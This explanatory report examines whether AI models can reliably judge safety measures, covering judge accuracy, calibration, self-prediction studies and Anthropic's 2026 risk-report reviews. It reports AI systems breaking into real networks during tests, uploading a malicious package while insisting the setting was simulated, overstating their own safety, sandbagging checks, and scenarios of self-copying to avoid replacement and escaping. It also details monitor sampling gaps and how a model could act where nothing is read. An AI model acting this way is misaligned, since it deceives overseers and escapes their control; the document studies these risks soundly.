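# Can AI systems be trusted to estimate how well safety measures on them work?

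## What does it mean for an AI to estimate how well a safety measure works?

Companies that build AI systems add safety measures to them, such as training that teaches a system to refuse dangerous requests, filters that block dangerous text, monitors that check what the system does, and sandboxes that cut it off from the outside world. Developers increasingly use AI models to judge how well these measures work. A model may grade thousands of answers as safe or harmful, predict its own behavior, rate the strength of a filter, or review the developer's written argument that a product is safe enough to release. Each of these tasks produces an effectiveness estimate, which is a number or verdict on how much harm a safety measure prevents or misses.

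### Language models and their safety measures

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the strength of the connections inside it (the weights) to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers turn the result into a usable assistant, largely by rewarding the kinds of answer that people rate well.

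Refusal training happens at this later stage. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests and expose it to jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers design to get round the refusals. This training changes the model's weights, whereas filters and monitors do not. A filter reads the user's request or the model's reply and blocks text that looks harmful. A monitor, often itself a language model, reads what the system does and flags suspected harm. Some monitors also read the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. None of these measures is fully reliable. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks against leading models, as Bengio and colleagues report, and some attacks get past filters too.

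### The quantity to be estimated

For a fixed set of attacks on a system, the effect of a safety measure is r₀ − r₁, where r₀ is the share of attacks that succeed without the measure and r₁ is the share that succeed with it. People often quote this difference as a fraction of r₀. Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains with the measure in place, and estimates of it usually start from r₁.

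To measure r₀, a developer needs a version of the system without the safety measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. The two named products are the same model with different safeguards.

How effective a safeguard appears depends on which figure is reported. VentureBeat cited results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. In a system that works through a graphical interface, attackers had broken through by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them. The safeguards cut the breach rate by 21.5 percentage points, or a little over a quarter, but a persistent attacker still got in more often than not. In a constrained coding environment,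 the same attack failed 200 times out of 200 without safeguards, so they had nothing to prevent. Simply calling the safeguards effective would leave out these details, which is one reason to publish the breach rates with and without safeguards together.

The choice of attacks also matters. *AEGIS* (2026) presents a defence for models that take audio input. Across 18 pairings of model and test set, it lowered the average rate of unsafe replies from 17.9% to 0.4% when training included material from the test set's domain. When training excluded the test set altogether, the rate fell to 2.6%, which is still a large improvement but more than six times as high as 0.4%. The defence also increased refusals of harmless requests by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

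A failure rate on a test also doesn't measure real-world risk on its own. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates. They propose multiplying the failure rate by how common the request is in real use. In one of their examples, a model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones. After adjusting for how common such requests are, they estimated about 1 and 7 failures per 100,000 queries, so a twofold gap on the test became a sixfold gap in exposure. An estimate of risk also has to include severity, because risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it is. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm.

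### Why developers ask models

The simplest reason to use an AI is the volume of material. After several Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, that review alone would have taken one person more than 75 working years.

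Cost supports the same conclusion. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls manual grading prohibitively expensive for large-scale red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points.

Access to context is a less obvious advantage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Few outside experts get that much access, and none could search so widely in that time.

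### Four kinds of estimate and what would refute them

The most common kind of estimate starts from single outputs. A judge, meaning a language model that grades a model's outputs or actions, labels each one, and the developer adds up the labels. If the judge calls 40 replies in 1,000 harmful, the estimated rate is 4%. The developer can check this estimate against ground truth, meaning correct answers obtained independently of the judge, which here are usually careful human labels for the same replies. Sensitivity and specificity measure the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged.

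*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) carried out such a check on 200 replies, half of which the judge had called unsafe and half safe. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93%, but 13 of its 14 errors were harmful replies that it had called safe. Within the sample, it caught 99 of 112 harmful replies (a sensitivity of 88%) and passed 87 of 88 harmless ones (a specificity of 99%). The 88% overstates the judge's sensitivity on a typical set, where it would flag a far smaller share of replies. If it flags one reply in ten, and its error rates among flagged and passed replies match the sample's, it misses more harmful replies than it catches, and the true rate of harm is about 22% rather than the reported 10%. The paper describes its own under-estimates as mild, which is right only if the judge flags a large share of replies. Anyone who knows both sensitivity and specificity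 can correct the total with a simple formula, but to learn the sensitivity, people have to read replies that the judge passed, because reading only the flagged ones reveals only false alarms.

A model can also predict its own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request or comply. This prediction is easy to check by making the request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, had four models predict their responses to 300 requests, then gave them the requests in a fresh conversation. A mismatch shows that the prediction was wrong, but a match is weaker evidence that the model can predict its behaviour in ordinary use if it behaves differently in tests.

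Sometimes a developer asks a model for a number, such as the share of attacks a filter stops. An estimate of 95% can be tested with new attacks. About 50 out of 1,000 should get through, and if 120 do, the estimate is off by about ten standard deviations, at least for attacks of that type. Other estimates are much harder to test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses both human specialists and simulated "LLM experts" to answer questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a given type of malware if it had full access to a model of a given ability. It uses a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see anonymous feedback and revise over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) sets out to evaluate language models as the experts in such studies. Testing a probability of 10% requires a record of many such estimates with known outcomes, and no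 such record exists for rare catastrophes. For those, the model's estimates can only be compared with the estimates of human experts, who may be wrong themselves.

The last kind of estimate is a judgment of whether a safety case is sound. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Google framework under which the company assesses its safety measures by making a safety case, which considers, among other things, how likely someone is to circumvent them. A model that judges such a case sound can be wrong in two ways.

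A safety argument's conclusion may not follow from its evidence. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development, and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk. That conclusion could still be true. An argument may also leave out a relevant fact. The same report did not consider the platforms on which contractors rate and test Claude, where the filters against help with biological weapons were off from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web. A reviewer could have checked every step of the report's reasoning without discovering this. Anthropic has since revised its February rating from very low to low.

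### Calibration and discrimination

Models often state how confident they are in a verdict. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of its verdicts at 90% confidence should be correct. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 verdicts and 75 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. When confidence levels vary, researchers group verdicts by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines this average, called expected calibration error, which is 0.15 in the example.

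The Brier score works case by case. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The model in the example scores (75 × 0.1² + 25 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.21. Had it stated 75% every time, it would have scored 0.1875. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a standard way of splitting the score:

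Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, which is 0.15² = 0.0225 here. Uncertainty depends only on the share of correct verdicts, and equals 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Resolution measures how well the stated confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is zero because the model gave all 100 verdicts the same confidence. If the model had stated 75% for every verdict, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence still wouldn't have helped anyone find the 25 mistakes.

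Finding bad cases requires discrimination, the ability to score them worse than good ones, whatever the absolute scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores worse than a randomly chosen good one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A judge can easily have one of the two qualities without the other. For example, suppose three judges each state the probability of harm for 100 replies, of which 10 are harmful.

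| Judge | Score for each harmful reply | Score for each harmless reply | Harmful replies implied by the total | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.117 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

Judge A ranks the replies perfectly but is badly calibrated. Its scores imply 31 harmful replies, and a cut-off at 0.5 would flag none of them. Judge B's scores imply the right total but don't distinguish one reply from another, yet its Brier score is better than A's. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) recommends the Brier score because it penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration, but a single figure cannot show which fault a judge has, and the remedies differ. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) notes that rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.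 With some human-labelled cases, a developer could therefore turn A into C by rescaling its scores, but no rescaling would help B.

Real models show the same split. In Gondil's experiment, Llama 3.1 405B was good at distinguishing requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but it predicted refusal too readily. Its calibration error was 0.216, and only 80% of its predictions were right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of reading a model's confidence and found nearly equal calibration errors, between 0.036 and 0.043, although the question sets differed somewhat. One of the three had more than double the resolution of the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence can be poor on both measures. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, its calibration error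 ranged from 0.16 to 0.27, and its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.60, barely better than guessing.

Which failing matters more depends on how the developer uses the scores. A developer who adds them up to get a rate of harm needs them to be calibrated, but one who uses them to decide which transcripts a person should read can tolerate a distorted scale as long as the worst cases rank highest.

### Three sources of error

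A model may lack the skill to judge how well a safety measure works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared model judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from typical attack tests, and on average the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. They also consistently overstated how often attacks succeed, and this bias does not cancel out over thousands of verdicts as random mistakes tend to.

In bias without intent, the model can do the task, but something in the situation skews its answer. In the worst incident Anthropic investigated, a configuration error had connected Claude Mythos 5's security exercise to the open internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. The model was capable of recognising a real system, because separate copies were much more likely to do so when Anthropic showed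 them the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested on the transcript also missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to the same false conclusion.

Deliberate misreporting means that the model has the right answer but gives a different one. One form is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in an evaluation. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1. It also reports that when this model judges the harm to be low, it complies more often than other recent Claude models with instructions to assert things it knows to be false.

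The same wrong verdict can come from lack of skill, bias, or deliberate withholding, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A more capable judge makes fewer mistakes from lack of skill, and a fresh copy that has not seen the biasing context may correct a bias. Neither helps much when a model knows the answer and withholds it, and extra capability could make the false answer more convincing. It is also not always possible to tell which source caused the error. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its replies, and analyses of its internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic classifies the case as biased reasoning, and concedes that its first account relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

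## Where do developers already rely on such estimates?

In its safety work, Anthropic relies on Claude models to monitor how its staff use Claude, review changes to the company's code, check training tasks for incentives to seek power, and search old transcripts for failures. In the summer of 2026, a Claude model also reviewed the company's assessment of the risks from Claude. Other developers may do something similar, but according to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards.

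Many of the details appear in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, which covers the company's models up to 15 July. The report deals with three dangers: misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developer would object to; the automation of research, especially AI research; and help with chemical and biological weapons.

### Claude's review of the risk report

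In its 24-minute review, Claude Mythos 5 assessed whether Anthropic's draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Claude began by declaring a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published.

One of Claude's criticisms was that part of the assessment is "more reassuring than the full record supports", as The Next Web quotes it. Another was that Anthropic's argument relies on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but the mechanism had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may pass it without having the quality the test is supposed to measure. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, raises a related worry that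 a company which knows what it will measure tends to manage the measurement, and notes that Claude's review raises it too. Last, Claude criticized Anthropic for redacting the whole of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail given more time, but it published anyway.

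At least as The Next Web describes the review, Claude gave no numerical estimate of how well any safety measure works, such as the share of harmful actions the company's monitors catch or how often a filter fails. The review therefore can't be scored the way a predicted catch rate could be. Some of its claims are easy to check, though. Anyone with Anthropic's records could find out whether the data mechanism had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic accepted that criticism.

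The review was useful because Claude had access to internal messages, documents and code. Claude disclosed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating from very low to low "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. An outsider with only the report could not have known that. The review's criticisms are stronger evidence than its praise, because a reviewer biased towards Anthropic would have praised the report anyway.

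But Anthropic asked Claude to compare the draft with what the company knew, so a failure that nobody had noticed could not count as an omission. For example, a Claude model broke into outside systems in January 2026, but nobody noticed this in the company's transcripts until August.

### What METR saw and found

METR reviewed two sections of the same report, with very different access to each. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the section on misalignment, which Claude had also reviewed, and is based solely on the internal version of the report. METR could therefore test whether the section's argument held together, while Claude could also check it against the company's messages and code. METR calls its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made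 no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication.

METR had far more information about automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. The review was part of a larger study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on that study at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

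METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but disagreed about whether they had crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by the automation of AI research, as an early warning of danger. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) states that Anthropic placed itself below that threshold in its public report. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

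*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report than in the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's own estimate for the autumn was also about two, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

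This dispute about the speed of research also affects safety measures. Anthropic plans to have several new measures ready by the time its models reach the threshold. One is a complete set of logs of its AI development, which AI would search for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. If Anthropic is late to recognise that its models have reached the threshold, these measures could be late too.

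Claude and METR did not contradict each other here, since Claude's criticisms were about misalignment and METR's objection was about the pace of research. But METR had found the kind of gap Anthropic had asked Claude to look for, between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. In an earlier review, METR had caught a smaller gap in the February report, where Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as negative.

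Outsiders can't fully check METR's work either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but readers have to take much of the evidence for them on trust.

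### Screening the contractor traffic

The report's section on biological weapons describes a different use of Claude, as a tool for searching exchanges from the eleven months when the filters were off on the contractor platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so finding the dangerous requests later required going back to the raw transcripts.

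To find out whether anyone had taken advantage of the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message sent in the period to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. The Next Web reports that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use, meaning that the information could serve both harmless and harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

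That conclusion depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 missed. Suppose three conversations had involved real misuse. If Sonnet 5 flagged 90% of harmful transcripts, and its misses were independent, the chance of missing all three would be one in 1,000. If it flagged only 50%, the chance would be one in eight. Anthropic could have roughly estimated this rate from the red-teamers' deliberate requests for harmful biological content, by checking what share of them Sonnet 5 flagged. The Next Web doesn't mention such a figure, or anyone reading the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag.

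Real misuse could also have gone unnoticed among the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. Staff read 30 red-teaming transcripts, and the screen had flagged 378. If the 30 came from those 378, and one of the 378 was real misuse, there was about an 8% chance that staff read it.

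Sonnet 5 may well have graded the messages accurately, and the screen covered every human message in the period. The more serious mistake came earlier, when Anthropic left the platforms out of its February risk assessment. A better grader could not have corrected that assessment, because nobody had run a grader on the platforms. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

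### Searching for unauthorised internet access

Anthropic's other large search looked for security tests in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A week later, Anthropic announced three incidents, which it had found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

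Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, to save time, the company had relied on an agentic search for this scan, meaning that an AI agent chose how to carry it out. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, the January break-in.

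A simple product shows how this kind of error differs from a grading error:

share of failures found = coverage × sensitivity

Coverage is the share of all failures that are in the material searched, and sensitivity is the share of those failures that the search finds. Anthropic's first search included three of the four known incidents and found all three, so on these four cases its coverage was 75% and its sensitivity was 100%. A better judge would still have missed the fourth incident, because its transcript was not in the material searched.

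Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included transcripts from many tests unrelated to security, from the environments in which it trains its models, and from subagents, which are extra agents that a model starts to handle parts of a task. Anthropic first filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the matches. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

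Finding all four incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, and all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. A different kind of failure might leave no web address for the first pass to detect, and Claude did not review the 98% of transcripts that the first pass set aside.

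Coverage was also the main problem with the safeguards that might have stopped the incidents. Anthropic later tested its safety measures on the three incidents it had first reported. The filters that keep Claude Fable 5 from helping with hacking would have stopped all three, and the filters on autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have stopped two. But during the incidents, the models were being tested without the security safeguards that ship with released models, which is standard practice for such tests. The type of monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation also made a clear error of judgement. It would have missed one incident, whereas the missing safeguards left the models unblocked in all three.

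Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. thezvi makes a similar point about the risk report, which argues that risk is low partly because Anthropic would notice if its models were behaving badly. Anthropic had not noticed these incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. It has since introduced more thorough monitoring.

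### Coverage in everyday monitoring

Routine monitoring inside Anthropic also leaves much unread, mostly by design. The risk report, which thezvi summarises, describes how it works. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the output of models that most staff use for agentic work, including all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. Claude Opus 4.8 reads both prompts and output in a quarter of cases where a model using the most common coding software might do something with a significant effect. The sample is 0.2% for other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. A second stage filters what the monitors flag, and researchers read about 50 records of agents' work each week.

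The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185. Without it, 50 false alarms would become 9,250, far more than the researchers could read. But it also discards some real cases, and in two of the results that thezvi discusses, it discarded most of them.

Where Anthropic samples only 0.2% of the traffic, a better monitor would make little difference. Suppose that the monitor has a sensitivity of 80%. It would catch 0.16% of harmful actions in that traffic, and a perfect monitor would catch 0.2%. Doubling the sample while keeping the weaker monitor would raise the figure to 0.32%. Sampling does much better against behaviour that a model repeats. If a model took 1,000 harmful actions, the weaker monitor would have about an 80% chance of catching at least one:

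1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.8)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

This assumes that the sampling and the monitor's misses are both random. They might not be, because a model that could tell which actions go unread could limit its harmful actions to those. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring.

According to thezvi, Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5, an unreleased successor called Model 2, and earlier models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, and none of them mentioned these gaps. A METR staff member who attacked the system found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. If the models really are unaware of the gaps, that is reassuring, because they are less likely to exploit them. But a developer that had relied on the models to list the weaknesses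 would have missed some of the most serious ones, and the developer couldn't tell from the answers alone whether a model had failed to think of them or had chosen not to mention them.

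## Can models predict their own behaviour?

When a developer asks a model whether its refusal training will work on a certain kind of request, the model has to predict what it would do. Models do this well when the right response is obvious, but much worse on requests where their behaviour varies. They also tend to describe themselves as safer and more capable than tests show them to be.

### Predicting refusals

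Gondil compared four models' predictions of whether they would refuse a request with what they actually did. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The 300 requests covered ten topics, including weapons, fraud and self-harm, and ranged from plainly safe questions to plainly harmful demands. Each request came in three wordings, which gave about 900 predictions per model. The models also rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5.

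| Model | Correct predictions | Calibration error | Correct where it usually answered | Correct where it usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 0.216 | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The last two columns cover requests that the model refused in only one or two of three wordings. Always predicting the more common response to each request would have been right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did no better than that, and the two Claude models did only a little better. Llama did worse on the requests it usually answered.

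For a safety estimate, the dangerous mistake is to predict a refusal and then comply. Claude Sonnet 4 made this mistake 60 times and the opposite one only 3 times, so a refusal rate calculated from its predictions would be about 6 percentage points too high. GPT-5.2 made more mistakes, but they were split 45 to 55 and would nearly cancel out. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong most often on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful", where 20.7% of its predictions were incorrect.

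For some models, stated confidence helped identify correct predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. A developer could accept the highest-confidence predictions and have a person check the rest. This rule would work poorly for Llama, because its most confident predictions were right only 76.3% of the time, less often than its predictions overall. It would also miss 80% of GPT-5.2's errors, which came at the highest confidence.

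The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8%. A partial refusal can still reveal something harmful, so a developer needs to define refusal before asking a model to predict its refusals.

High accuracy on this test may not require much self-knowledge. Gondil reports that the models refused 57% of the "likely harmful" requests and almost none of the borderline ones. If they also answered nearly all the milder requests and refused nearly all the clearly harmful ones, someone who had never used the models could score about 93% by predicting refusal for the two most harmful levels and an answer for everything else. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the same when predicting its own behaviour, and GPT-5.2 scored lower.

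### Self-knowledge or general knowledge?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to separate what a model knows about itself from what it knows about AI systems in general. They tested twelve model set-ups from six companies on nine behavioural evaluations, covering behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, lying under pressure, and breaking a policy while working as an agent. For each evaluation, they measured how often the model behaved this way under different conditions, asked the model to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions track the behaviour perfectly, and 0 means they don't track it at all.

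When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of 0.04 with what they actually did. Asking instead about "capable AI agents in general" raised the correlation to 0.16. When models were shown the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24 for predictions about themselves and a similar 0.28 for predictions about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The best predictor was the other models' average measured behaviour, at 0.53, which does not require asking the model anything.

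These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing distinctive to know about itself. The models did behave much alike on some of the evaluations. But on the tests of agents following a policy, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, and self-prediction was still poor. This may be partly because the models saw only the start of a long interaction.

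Asking models about themselves consistently made their answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave rates for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Self-reports were on average 19 points below the measured rates, and 42 points below on PropensityBench, a test of latent safety risks in agents.

The newer models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller models, though a modest improvement is within the margin of error. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviours they were trained on, but the training also changed how the models behaved, so a model could end up describing how it behaved before the training.

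Most AI assistants refuse plainly harmful requests, which would explain how models can do well on Gondil's test without knowing much about themselves. If a model's answers only describe AI assistants in general, they also can't show a developer what retraining that model achieved, because the description would stay much the same. Where nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar suggest using measurements of a similar model or asking about AI agents in general, which at least removes much of the flattery.

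### Stated values and actual choices

Models also tend to overrate themselves when asked about their values. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) had 24 models rate their own altruism on a 15-item questionnaire, then choose between a selfish and an altruistic option in 17 scenarios. On average, the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Eighteen overrated their altruism by more than 5 percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, rating itself 89% altruistic but choosing the altruistic option 56% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B underrated itself by 17 points.

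The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted into a percentage. There is no reason to expect a model with that rating to choose altruistically 77.5% of the time. The correlation avoids this problem because it measures only whether the models that claimed more altruism also showed more. It was 0.36, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 24 models. The choices were also hypothetical, because Andric asked the models to advise a friend.

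Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questionnaires have a more basic problem than flattery. An AI agent is a language model inside software that feeds it information and turns its output into actions. Inferring an agent's safety from a questionnaire requires assuming that the model's answers predict what it does inside that software, and that its behaviour in one situation predicts its behaviour in others. They focus on the first assumption and point out that answering a questionnaire differs from acting as an agent in what the model reads, which actions it can take, how its surroundings respond, and how it processes all this internally.

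In one of their examples, a model is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it will. A working agent might instead learn about a version update from a cheerful email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. It would have to work out that the update meant its own replacement, and nobody would have suggested that it copy itself. A model that answers "no" to the questionnaire has therefore not faced the situation that worries the developer.

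Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their case as preliminary and the question as empirical and open. Watching a model in invented scenarios also isn't guaranteed to predict its behaviour better than asking it. When Blandfort and Pawar tried this, behaviour in the scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour on the real evaluations. On one evaluation, a test of misaligned actions by agents, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.19 for the models' self-reports.

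### Predicting success at a task

Some arguments that a system is safe depend on the model being unable to do something, such as write malicious code that a monitor will miss. A developer might also ask the model whether it can do such things. Most of the evidence on whether models can accurately predict what they can do comes from ordinary programming tasks, where a test can show whether the model succeeded.

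Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before they attempted it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. More capable models did not predict their own success better in the Llama and GPT families, but they did in the Claude family.

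The companion post *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) shows how much this overconfidence can reduce an agent's earnings. It models an agent that can complete half of the tasks it is offered. The agent earns one unit for each task it accepts and completes, and loses one for each it accepts and fails. GPT-4.1's estimates were so high that an agent acting on them would accept every task and earn nothing on average. With the ideal cut-off, accepting only tasks that GPT-4.1 gave a chance of success above 97%, the agent would earn about 0.1 per task offered. If it knew exactly which tasks it could complete, it would earn 0.5. Correcting the overconfidence therefore recovered only about a fifth of the possible gain, because GPT-4.1 was also poor at ranking the tasks by how likely it was to complete them.

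When Barkan and colleagues showed models the results of their earlier attempts, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became choosier and earned much more, though all the models remained overconfident. Getting further into a long task did not reliably improve models' predictions. On 499 software tasks that allowed up to 70 tool uses each, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

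Poor self-knowledge is partly reassuring because it could make it harder for a model to escape. Barkan and colleagues' post considers a model trying to escape, which must judge which weaknesses in its safeguards it can exploit, because a failed attempt may get it shut down. Using performance on the Python tasks as a proxy for this judgement, they estimated that many models had about a 10% chance of escape, compared with 5% for a model choosing at random. They acknowledge that programming tasks are only a rough proxy, since escaping would also require the model to hide what it was doing.

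*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates made before, during and after work on 100 harder software tasks. A separate agent built on the same model made each estimate, so the results do not include any extra leniency a model might show towards actions in its own conversation.

| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
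| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
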